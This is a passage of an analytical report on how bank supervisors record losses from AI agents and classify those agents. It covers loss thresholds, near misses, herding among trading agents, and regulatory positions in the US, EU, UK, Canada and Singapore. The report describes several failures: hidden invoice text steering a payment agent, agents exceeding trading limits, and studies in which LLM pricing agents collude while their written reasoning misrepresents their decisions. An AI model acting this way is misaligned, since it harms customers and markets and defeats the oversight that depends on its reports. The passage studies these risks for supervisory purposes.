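| Treats each refund as a separate event | €12 each | €12 each | No |
| Groups them and recovers everything within five working days | None recorded | None recorded | No |
| Groups them and recovers 39,000 refunds within five working days | €12,000 | €12,000 | No |
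| Groups them and recovers 36,000 refunds within five working days | €48,000 | €48,000 | Yes |
| Groups them and recovers everything in the third week | €480,000 | €0 | No |

The EU's capital law, published on EUR-Lex, applies the €20,000 minimum to an event's net loss. The grouped event therefore counts only if at least 1,667 customers keep the money. Under the EBA's 2026 proposal, banks would individually report only losses above the legal thresholds, so supervisors would probably never hear about smaller ones.

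The bank should group the refunds. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, in its answers to banks' questions, treats all losses with a common trigger or root cause as one event. One of its examples is a data breach after which a bank reimburses many customers for fraud. A misunderstood instruction that leads to 40,000 refunds is similar. Where the loss multiplier applies, grouping would add about €210,000 to the capital requirement of the earlier bank with a business indicator component of €720 million.

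Grouping works only if somebody notices the common cause. Suppose the agent instead makes the same mistake in separate conversations over 18 months, about 74 times a day. In the accounts, these refunds look like the goodwill payments that banks make anyway, so nobody has a reason to investigate them. A validator is more likely to notice the mistake. If the agent decides 5,000 fee requests a day, 74 mistakes is an error rate of about 1.5%. A daily check of 200 random decisions would find about three mistakes, compared with one at an accepted error rate of 0.5%, and within a few weeks the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

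If all 40,000 refunds go out in one afternoon, the accounts department will probably notice before any validator does.

### Near misses and profitable breaches

Suppose hidden text in an invoice causes the invoice agent to try to send €45,000 to a new account, and the payment software refuses because the account is not on the approved list. The bank has lost nothing, and the refused payment is evidence that its agent follows instructions from outsiders. But the validators may never see that evidence, because the log of refused payments may go to a payments team with no reason to pass it on.

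Banks also have few chances to learn from one another's near misses. Every case study in the consultation on AI adoption by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial authorities, is a success story, according to Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*. The company asked for at least one that is not, such as a near miss or a case where an agent's limits failed.

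Profitable breaches are harder to find because nobody wants to complain about them. If the price had risen by 7.5% in the earlier bond example, the bank would have gained €300,000 from the agent's €4 million excess over its limit and recorded no loss event.

Loss data therefore understate how often agents exceed their limits. If an agent exceeds its limit by €4 million, the price has to fall by at least 0.5% before the loss on the excess reaches €20,000. If prices rise as often as they fall, fewer than half of such breaches will appear in the data. Validation can add to the problem if it scores a trading agent only on its returns, because a profitable breach then looks like good performance and might even lead a manager to raise the agent's limit.

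### Authority that grows step by step

An agent can gain a lot of power without anybody deciding that it should. Suppose clerks at first approve every payment the invoice agent prepares. After two months with almost nothing to correct, the bank lets it pay up to €5,000 without approval, and a few months later up to €50,000. During a busy quarter, a manager also lets it add new suppliers, and nobody withdraws the permission afterwards.

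Each decision is defensible. But at 40 invoices a day, the most the agent can pay without approval has risen from nothing to €200,000 a day and then to €2 million, and it can now pay accounts that no person has checked. No loss has occurred, and the language model may be the same one the validators approved. The validators will catch the change only if the bank treats a new permission like a new model.

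Human checks can weaken even if the written limits stay the same. Certavixx Technologies describes formal oversight becoming routine approval as people come to trust the system. The company gives no figures, so this is a plausible account of how control is lost, but it doesn't show how often that happens at banks.

### Harm that other people bear

Now suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake and overcharges 40,000 customers €12 each. If nobody notices, the only trace is €480,000 of extra fee income for the bank. If the bank repays the customers in the same accounting period, there is no operational loss under the Basel rules. If it repays them in the next period, the full €480,000 counts as a "timing loss", meaning an error that distorted one year's accounts and costs money in another. Customers are harmed almost as much in one repayment case as in the other, and they are harmed most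 when nobody notices and no loss is recorded.

None of these figures includes a customer's own costs, such as a rent payment that failed because €12 was missing. Validators might find the overcharging if they check fees against the price list.

Other firms can lose money in the same way. If the agent misreads due dates and pays 300 small suppliers €4,000 each a month late, the bank keeps €1.2 million for an extra 30 days and earns about €3,000 at 3% interest. Unless the suppliers claim compensation, the bank records only this gain, though some suppliers may have had to borrow to pay their staff. The Basel text also excludes costs that an outside service provider pays instead of the bank. If the language model's provider compensates the suppliers directly, the bank has no loss to record, even though its agent caused the delay.

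### Reputation and strategy

Suppose a fraud-checking agent wrongly freezes 3,000 of a bank's 2 million cards on the Friday before a public holiday, and staff unfreeze them on Tuesday. Newspapers report it, and 400 customers move their salaries to another bank. If the bank pays no compensation, it has no loss event to record. A model validator might not object either, because 3,000 cards are 0.15% of the total, which may be below the accepted rate of false alarms. The harm comes from the timing, which an average error rate does not measure.

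Strategic damage falls even further outside both systems. Suppose a bank dismisses its accounts staff because the agent works well, and two years later the AI company triples its price. The bank pays because it can no longer do the work itself. The extra cost is an ordinary business expense rather than an operational loss, and the agent may still pass every model test.

### Agents that act alike

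Suppose ten banks have trading agents built on the same language model, each with a limit of €10 million, and a false report spreads that a retailer cannot refinance its debts. All ten agents read it, and each sells €8 million of the retailer's bonds. Trading in these bonds rarely reaches €80 million in a week, so the price drops sharply. Each bank's validators see an agent that reacted to news and stayed within its limit. Any loss is an ordinary market loss, so the banks record no operational event. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concludes that no single firm's records can show whether agents herd or collude.

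#### How similar are the models?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make similar trading decisions for reasons other than mispricing. The researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times. The researchers averaged the answers, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared the remainder for all 21 pairs of models.

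The remainders were more alike for pairs of more capable models. Capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on which of two capability scores the researchers used. Coming from the same company had no significant effect of its own. If that holds generally, a group of banks gains little protection by choosing different AI companies.

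The mathematics shows why similarity matters. Suppose N agents each have a remainder with variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies, and suppose the average correlation between two agents is ρ. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

As more agents join, the first part shrinks because individual quirks cancel out, but the second part stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second part at 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. With 100 agents, the variance of the average is about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 for 100 independent agents. At this correlation, 100 agents provide about as much diversity as two independent ones.

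*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier study of a prediction market, where people bet on future events. In that study, ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The formula above would give an average correlation of about 0.68 for that group.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations, and the statistical tests probably make the link with capability look more certain than it is. The remainders also include sensible reactions to the same analyst's opinion, some of which human traders would share. Ross and colleagues did not test people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared models with people, but in coordination games rather than trading. When players had no incentive to match, the models' choices were much more alike than people's.

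#### When similarity helps and when it hurts

Agents that agree with one another can make market prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The traders were copies of one language model and "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. They repeated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 2.0. With each model, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders grew. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

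They then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's information in every round. Mixed, generic commentary did no harm. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed true value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. When the true value rose to 120 and the price was still near 100, many agents concluded that the asset was too expensive and sold it. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's moved the price in the right direction, whereas every order did with the generic commentary.

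The simulation shows that false information can turn a group of stabilising traders into a destabilising one. It doesn't show how likely this is, because each market contained only copies of a single model, all reading the same misleading text. The real market for the retailer's bonds would also include people and other programs, and some of these traders would buy when the price fell too far. Each version of the commentary test was run only three times. A related danger is that similar agents will all sell when prices reach the same preset level. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes this as mechanistically plausible but doesn't test it.

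#### Collusion without an agreement

Agents may also push prices up together. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* summarises an experiment in which GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. In another experiment, AI firms that chose how much to produce divided the markets among themselves.

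*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used a continuous double auction, a setting closer to finance in which buyers and sellers post offers at any time and trade when the offers match. According to the survey, the AI sellers colluded much more when they could message one another. Pressure from an authority figure increased collusion, and regulatory oversight reduced it.

The survey describes a study in which reading the agents' written reasoning failed to catch collusion. The model that colluded the most stated its cooperative intent openly, but its written reasoning did not match how it reached its decisions. The model whose written reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level.

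Suppose two banks use agents to set currency exchange fees, and each agent settles on a high fee because the other does. Both banks record healthy income. A validator at either bank would see an agent that meets its profit target, and nothing would appear in the banks' loss data unless an authority fined them. In the EU, the fine would fall under category 4.3, which the European Commission uses for breaches of competition law as well as market abuse.

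Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, and few researchers have observed AI agents trading with one another in a live market. Even so, some regulators fear that rogue agents could undermine global financial stability, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, October 2026). The article's sources said that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. One bank's answers cannot reveal herding, but a supervisor who combined many banks' answers could at least find out which banks depend on the same models.

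### Do other reporting channels fill the gaps?

#### Major ICT incidents in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) fills more of the gaps than any other channel. Since January 2025 it has required EU banks to report major ICT incidents to their supervisors. Under the 2024 regulation that sets the thresholds, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that may cause data losses or meets at least two other criteria. These include:

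- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients
- more than 10% of the service's usual daily transactions
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for critical functions
- effects in at least two EU countries
- reputational harm, such as media coverage or repeated complaints
- costs and losses above €100,000

The regulation's preamble, reproduced on Eurlexa, calls for cost calculations that match the operational risk rules as far as possible, but the two still differ because a bank ignores recoveries when it applies the €100,000 threshold. The 40,000 mistaken refunds cost €480,000 and, if 300,000 customers have the card, affect 13% of them. That meets two criteria even if the bank recovers all the money on the fourth day and omits the event from its loss data. Incidents with the same apparent root cause that happen at least twice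 in six months can also count together as one major incident.

It is less clear whether the refunds count as an ICT incident. DORA defines one as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, and here nobody broke in and nothing stopped working. The act also covers payment-related incidents, which only have to harm payment data or payment services, and the bank could report the refunds on that basis. Incident reporting helps little with most other harms, because a blocked payment or a profitable breach harms no service and an agent's growing permissions are not an event.

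#### Formats and AI-specific reports

In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of fields for reporting operational incidents, including cyber-attacks. It is meant to let a bank active in several countries describe a failure the same way to each authority. FIRE sets no reporting threshold, and national authorities decide whether to adopt it and which incidents banks must report. It could make it easier to see that several banks had the same fault on the same day, but only for incidents they already have to report.

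The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In banking, the main high-risk use is assessing people's creditworthiness, so the invoice, refund and trading agents would normally fall outside this duty. A credit agent that discriminated against applicants could fall within it, which would help with one kind of harm to customers. According to Certavixx Technologies, the EU has deferred its high-risk obligations to the end of 2027.

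The act separately requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A developer could be the only company that sees that one faulty update has harmed customers at ten banks, so these reports might eventually reveal shared failures. But most losses of a few hundred thousand euros would probably not be serious enough to report.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Adoption is voluntary, but seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory for anyone who uses it. The OECD's definitions cover AI hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents, so they can include near misses.

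Public databases such as the OECD's incident monitor and the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press reports, and journalists rarely hear about payments that banks block. They are more useful for public failures such as Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift of its cryptocurrency. They have no minimum loss for inclusion, but small losses are less likely to make the news.

### Were loss data ever meant to do this?

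A supervisor could fairly reply that banks collect loss data to measure what failures cost them, because their capital has to cover those costs. Conduct rules, consumer law and competition law protect everyone else. Adding customers' losses to the database would mix money the bank lost with money it kept, and the capital formula would no longer measure the bank's own losses.

This is a good argument for keeping harm to others out of the loss totals. The two systems are also connected, since compensation that a bank pays under consumer law becomes an operational loss. But consumer law usually takes effect only after somebody notices the harm. If one in 500 of the 40,000 overcharged customers complains, the bank receives 80 complaints, perhaps spread over many months and branches. Most people would not check a €12 fee, and those who did might think they had misread the price list. Competition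 law has a different problem, because it generally requires some agreement or coordination between firms, and the pricing agents in the experiments reached high prices without being told to cooperate.

The objection also does not cover near misses, profitable breaches or growing authority. These concern the bank's own future losses, which consumer law is not meant to address and which its capital may have to absorb. For example, an agent that breaks its limits profitably this year may do so at a loss next year.

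## How have supervisors classified AI agents so far?

US federal supervisors don't treat AI agents as models or as a separate risk. In April 2026 they left agents out of their guidance on model risk, and in November the OCC told its examiners to look for an agent's effects in the risk categories banks already use. The UK's 2023 guidance and Canada's 2025 guideline define a model broadly enough to include most agents. Singapore has proposed guidelines that cover AI whether or not it counts as a model.

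### The April 2026 exclusion

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) excluded AI agents from their SR 26-2 guidance in a footnote on its third page, according to Roval AI's company blog post *SR 26-2 lands* (2026). The agencies explained in one sentence that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and "agentic AI models" are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the guidance to national banks, gives no further explanation.

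The footnote limits what the guidance covers but does not settle whether agents are models. The agencies implied that some are by writing "agentic AI models". A bank can therefore conclude from the exclusion that this guidance does not apply to its invoice agent, but not that the agent is an operational risk.

On the same day, the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance and three other documents on models, including the booklet its examiners had used to review them. Banks that had been validating their agents under the 2011 guidance received no replacement for that purpose. In the next sentence of the footnote, the agencies say that each bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything outside the new guidance. Roval AI concludes that the agencies expect banks to write their own rules for agents. In an opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't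 a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) likewise argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

Excluding agents from SR 26-2 probably changed less than it might seem. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even if it had covered agents, a bank that never tested its invoice agent would not have faced criticism for ignoring the guidance. But banks and examiners lost a method that both knew.

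#### Where the boundary falls

The exclusion also means that the guidance covers only part of what many agents do. A lending agent might collect an applicant's documents, work out the applicant's income, and send that figure to a conventional credit scoring model, which returns a probability of default. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent.

If the agent reads a yearly income of $48,000 as a monthly one, the scoring model receives a yearly income of $576,000. It correctly calculates a very low probability of default from that figure, and the bank makes a bad loan. A validator who examines only the scoring model will find nothing wrong. Since the guidance covers the misuse of models, the bank could treat the error as a misuse of the scoring model. But the agent misused it, and the agencies excluded agents from the guidance. A sensible bank would test the agent and the model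 together, which the guidance neither requires nor prevents.

#### The promised request for information

In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. DefenseStorm (2026), a security company that works with banks, reported that the agencies had not issued it by mid-June. Its status after that is unclear. The request would only ask for public comments, so it would not bind anyone, and a new rule or new guidance would take longer.

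### What examiners did in the meantime

Examiners began asking about AI without waiting for guidance. By June 2026 they were raising it during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Reuters later reported that regulators wanted to know which advanced models banks used, what limits banks placed on them and how they monitored them. For an agent, those questions are more useful than whether it counts as a model. For example, an examiner would learn more about the possible damage from a limit of $50,000 a payment, to approved suppliers only, than from the agent's error rate.

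During the same months, senior officials were encouraging banks to use AI. The OCC's spring risk report supported generative and agentic AI as a way to modernise the financial system and keep banks of all sizes competitive, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. That approach requires a way to decide which uses are low-risk, and the April guidance offered none for agents.

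### The OCC's November framework

The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November, six and a half months after the exclusion. *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC page announcing the bulletin, describes a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use super intelligence (SI), the official US term for AI, in their ordinary business. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had signed the April guidance, but the OCC issued this framework alone, so it applies to examinations of national banks and the other institutions the OCC supervises.

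In a footnote, the OCC says that the April principles apply to SI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic SI. The OCC again calls the technology novel and rapidly evolving, which was the reason the three agencies gave for leaving it out in April. This time it wrote a framework anyway, which it expects to revise regularly. Rapid change may be a good reason to write guidance loosely, but the November framework makes it seem a weaker reason to write none.

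#### No category of its own

The central instruction is that examiners "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category". In the OCC's view, SI can introduce, amplify or modify risks in existing categories, such as operational risk, credit risk and compliance risk (the risk of breaking laws or rules). Model risk is not among the OCC's examples, but the framework supplements practice in both model risk and operational risk, as well as in governance, technology and compliance.

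An examiner who follows this instruction would classify each failure by the type of risk involved, rather than assign the agent itself to a category. If the invoice agent makes a duplicate payment, that is operational risk. If it pays a company on a sanctions list, that is compliance risk. If the bank's lending agent misjudges borrowers, that is credit risk. Banks already treat employees in a similar way, since employees are not a risk category of their own.

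The OCC also does not require a bank to set a separate SI risk appetite, a statement of how much of the risk the board is willing to accept. Morrison Foerster lists setting one among the steps a board and senior management may take.

#### Six groups of questions

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The table applies them to the invoice agent, assuming a US national bank runs it with a limit of $50,000 per payment.

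| Pillar | What an examiner may consider | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | It may pay approved suppliers but not add new ones |
| Risk | What happens if an action is wrong, and whether the bank can reverse it | A supplier may refuse to return $43,200 |
| Control | Human approval, model risk practices, data, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity | A clerk approves unusual payments, and the bank limits which systems the agent can reach |
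| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | A named manager in the accounts department sees its errors each week |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect and contain a failure and carry on | Staff can switch the agent off and pay bills by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | The bank repeats its duplicate payment tests after each model update |

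Several of these considerations address weaknesses in ordinary validation. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. One payment of $48,000 that should have been $4,800 would not be visible in an average. The firm also reports that how broad an agent's permissions are may count as part of the "attack surface", the points where an attacker can get in. On that view, letting the invoice agent add suppliers makes the bank easier to attack, even if the agent never makes a mistake on its own.

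Model risk management is one part of one pillar. Its principles may be "instructive", but a bank may adapt them to a system that changes quickly, gives different answers to the same question, or depends on a model that an outside company keeps updating.

The OCC also considers agents that do not belong to the bank. Resilience planning may include those that use the bank's channels, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in to pay a bill. The bank would not validate that assistant or include it in its list of models, since the bank did not build, buy or choose it.

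#### Ranking uses by consequence

The OCC suggests that a bank may rank its uses of SI by what could happen if a use goes wrong, how much agency the bank transfers, and how closely people oversee the use. Technical sophistication is not one of the criteria. Transfer of agency seems to mean how far the system decides and acts in place of a person.

A bank might run three systems. The first uses the newest and most capable language model on the market to draft internal memos, which staff rewrite before anyone relies on them. The second is an invoice agent that runs on an older, cheaper model and pays up to $50,000 without approval. The third is a fixed program that moves money between customers' accounts overnight whenever a balance falls below a set level. Under the OCC's criteria, the memo assistant ranks last, even though it is the most sophisticated, because a bad draft does little harm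 and a person reads every one.

The overnight program closely matches the "simple rules-based agent" that the OCC gives as an example of a risky system, but it contains no AI model, and the April guidance excludes it. If a bank reads the November framework this way, the framework covers systems that few people would call AI, because those systems have the authority to act.

The criteria are less clear for an agent that makes many small decisions. Suppose the refund agent discussed earlier works at a US bank and refunds $12 at a time. One wrong refund has almost no consequence, which points to a low ranking, but a misunderstood instruction that leads to 40,000 refunds would cost $480,000, which points to a higher one. Morrison Foerster's classification factors include reversibility, financial impact and the scope of permissions, but not the number of decisions. The firm lists volume only among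 the factors that decide how much human involvement to require. A careful bank would rank the agent by what it could do in an afternoon. The phrase "potential consequences" allows that reading, but it also allows a bank to consider one refund at a time.

#### Two kinds of human oversight

The framework distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. Watching counts only if the person has both the authority and the practical ability to step in.

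The second condition is hard to meet with a fast agent. If the refund agent issues 40,000 refunds over four hours, it makes about 167 a minute. An employee who notices the problem and stops the agent after ten minutes has already let through about 1,670 refunds, worth $20,000, which might be tolerable. If the agent instead sends payments of $50,000 at one a second, ten minutes costs $30 million. An employee with an off switch would be a reasonable control for the refunds but almost useless for the large payments, so a bank would need prior approval or a spending limit for those.

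#### No duty to add the risks up

The OCC says its framework may help banks trace how SI affects several risk categories, "while not inferring any requirement to aggregate SI risk", that is, to add up what SI contributes to each category and report the total.

Suppose a bank uses one rented language model for invoices, refunds, complaints, customer advice and trading, and a faulty update costs it $2 million in each area. Its reports could show modest increases in operational, compliance and market risk across five departments, and the board might never see that a single fault had cost $10 million. Under the framework, internal reports may cover incidents and concentrations, such as dependence on one supplier, according to Morrison Foerster. A bank that reported on concentrations would find the common cause, but the framework does not require it to.

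#### How much force it has

The framework creates no requirements for banks. Its verbs are mostly "may" and "could", and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). However, the instruction against a separate category does bind the OCC's own staff.

The framework will probably influence banks more than its status implies. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observes that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind. If a bank knows its examiner may ask who can switch off the invoice agent, it has a good reason to find out beforehand. But if nobody can, the examiner cannot cite the framework as a rule that the bank has broken.

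### The state supervisors' playbook

State supervisors published examination material before the OCC did. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state banking agencies, released an AI framework for state examiners, according to the copy of its announcement at Targeted News Service. The framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies, including many money transfer firms and mortgage lenders. It supplies questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

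State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, not by assets, according to Pape. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citibank are all national banks supervised by the OCC. So most US banks have a state examiner with a dedicated set of AI questions, while the largest have an OCC examiner who should treat AI as part of the existing categories.

The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because both documents sort AI uses by risk and are meant for examiners, not banks. Two examiners could ask the same questions about the same invoice agent but record the answers in different places, one in an AI review and the other under operational risk. By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks what to expect when documenting their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*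 (2026).

### Criticism from attorneys general and the Senate

State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have attacked the federal approach for leaving agents out. Pape (2026) reported on 24 September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had been excluding agentic AI from their guidance all year. Six weeks later the OCC issued its framework, which partly answers this complaint by giving examiners of national banks a document about agents. But the framework is not enforceable, and the April exclusion stands.

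The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request focuses more on cyber-attacks that use AI than on banks' own agents, but the policies also affect what an examiner can do about a badly controlled agent.

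The policies probably include a joint rule by the OCC and the FDIC on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix something. Under the October 2025 proposal, examiners could issue such a notice only for a breach of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that had materially harmed the bank's financial condition or could reasonably be expected to do so. Risk to the government's deposit insurance fund also counted. If the final rule kept that test, a weak control over an agent would often not be serious enough for a notice. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of capital loses $3 million a year because its invoice agent pays some bills twice. That is 0.06% of its capital, which is hard to call material. An examiner could mention the problem informally but might be unable to require a repair. Examiners could still issue a notice if a lending agent discriminated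 against applicants, because discrimination breaks the law whatever it costs the bank.

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, defends the changes as a "return to risk-based supervision" in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, a copy of the agency's announcement. The agency wants to direct examiners to the most significant risks and give banks more certainty about when they will face formal action. This aim is reasonable for familiar risks, whose size examiners can judge from experience, but it suits agents less well because their losses may stay small until someone raises a limit or an update goes wrong. A failure that loses $3 million when payments are limited to $50,000 each could lose much more when the limit is $5 million, and examiners would then be responding to losses that had already happened.

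The agencies also defend their approach as technologically neutral. The OCC says it expects banks to act safely and lawfully whether their methods are traditional or new, so an agent needs no special rule to be subject to supervision. This general duty does apply to agents, but it is too vague for a bank or an examiner to tell easily how many test payments are enough.

### The United Kingdom

The same invoice agent would probably count as a model under UK rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, defines a model in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and in effect since May 2024. The definition resembles the US one, but it requires only that a method produce an "output", which may be quantitative or qualitative and need not be an estimate.

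By that test, the agent's email to a supplier and its decision to match an invoice to an order both count as model outputs. The PRA's definition less clearly covers the tools the agent uses to pay, since making a payment is more than producing an output. A UK bank would have good grounds for validating the language model together with the instructions it receives, but weaker grounds for claiming that this covers the whole agent.

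The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if those methods are not models. The overnight transfer program might therefore face some of the same scrutiny in the UK, whereas the US model guidance excludes it.

SS1/23 applies more narrowly than its definition suggests. It covers only banks that have permission to calculate some of their capital requirements with their own models, which are mostly the larger ones, so a small bank without that permission is outside its scope even if it uses an identical invoice agent.

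The UK places an agent under model risk for its outputs and under operational resilience for the service it supports. Since March 2025, UK banks have had to show that they can keep their important services running within limits they set for tolerable disruption, whatever the cause. If an agent that processes customers' payments fails for two days, the bank is responsible for the interruption, whether or not the agent counts as a model.

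UK authorities have been wary of treating AI as a category of its own. In 2023 the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, reported that many respondents to a consultation on AI thought a regulatory definition of it would not be useful. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, organised its analysis of AI around four areas where harm could arise, all of which could involve agents: banks' core decisions, financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber-attacks.

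### Canada

Canada has the broadest national definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, expressly including AI and machine learning methods, that processes input data to generate "results". An agent's reading of an invoice, its email to a supplier and its choice of the next step are all results of an AI method.

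OSFI also counts operational and reputational consequences as model risk, along with financial ones, and lists improper or unintended use among the causes. The earlier leak of one supplier's bank details to another would therefore be model risk in Canada, though it probably falls outside the US agencies' 2026 definition.

A Canadian bank can therefore face the same failure as both a model risk and an operational risk. If its invoice agent overpays a supplier who keeps the money, the bank has to correct the model under E-23 and also has an operational loss, which counts toward its capital requirement if it is large enough. OSFI can treat the failure as both because E-23 covers how a bank manages the agent, while the capital rules cover how it counts the loss.

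OSFI expects the institutions it supervises to follow its guidelines and can intervene when they do not, although the guidelines are not laws. The Canadian classification will therefore have more force than either US document from May 2027.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has moved from treating AI as a kind of model towards treating it as a separate subject. In December 2024 it published observations from a review of banks under the title of AI model risk management. In November 2025 it dropped the word "model" and proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents, and it addresses how firms use AI systems as well as the models inside them.

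Under the proposal, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. Reliance and impact resemble the OCC's criteria of agency, oversight and consequence, but complexity does not, since the OCC tells examiners that technical sophistication matters less than what a system may do. In Singapore, the memo assistant built on the newest model would score higher on complexity than the overnight transfer program, but it might still get a lower overall rating because its impact is low and staff rewrite every draft.

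MAS guidelines carry no legal penalties, but how well a firm follows them can affect the supervisor's assessment of its risk. The proposal would give banks a one-year transition period after MAS issues the final version, whose details may differ from the consultation draft. Singaporean banks would still record losses caused by their agents under the Basel event types, so AI would be a category for managing risk but not for counting losses.

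### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot make rules for banks, so its 2026 consultation on AI adoption cannot classify AI agents legally. A bank that wants to know whether its agent is a model has to ask its national supervisor.

The FSB's analysis nonetheless affects how those supervisors think. Its November 2024 report identified four weaknesses that AI could worsen: dependence on a few suppliers, similar behaviour across markets, cyber-attacks, and a group made up of model risk, data quality and governance. Model risk is only part of the fourth. The ten trading agents that all sell the same retailer's bonds would fall under similar behaviour across markets, which no single bank's model risk or operational risk department is responsible for.

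### The positions compared

The EU is the only authority in the table with a binding text, and that text concerns losses after they happen.

| Jurisdiction | Document | Date | Binding? | Where an agent lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, three federal agencies | SR 26-2, also OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | 17 April 2026 | No | Outside the model risk guidance |
| US, national banks | OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | 4 November 2026 | No, a guide for examiners | In existing categories such as operational, compliance or credit risk |
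| US, state-supervised firms | Framework of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors | 16 September 2026 | No, a resource for examiners | In an AI review with its own questions and risk tiers |
| EU | Delegated Regulation 2026/1167 | In force 23 September 2026 | Yes | In operational risk once it causes a loss, sometimes marked as model risk |
| UK | PRA Supervisory Statement SS1/23 | May 2023, in effect May 2024 | No, supervisory expectations | Probably a model at larger banks, with operational resilience rules alongside |
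| Canada | OSFI Guideline E-23 | September 2025, in effect 1 May 2027 | Not law, but OSFI expects compliance | A model, while its losses count as operational |
| Singapore | Proposed MAS guidelines on AI risk management | November 2025 | No, a proposal | In AI risk management, whether or not it is a model |
| International | FSB consultation on AI adoption | 2026 | No | Wherever national supervisors put it |

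## Do agents need a risk category of their own?

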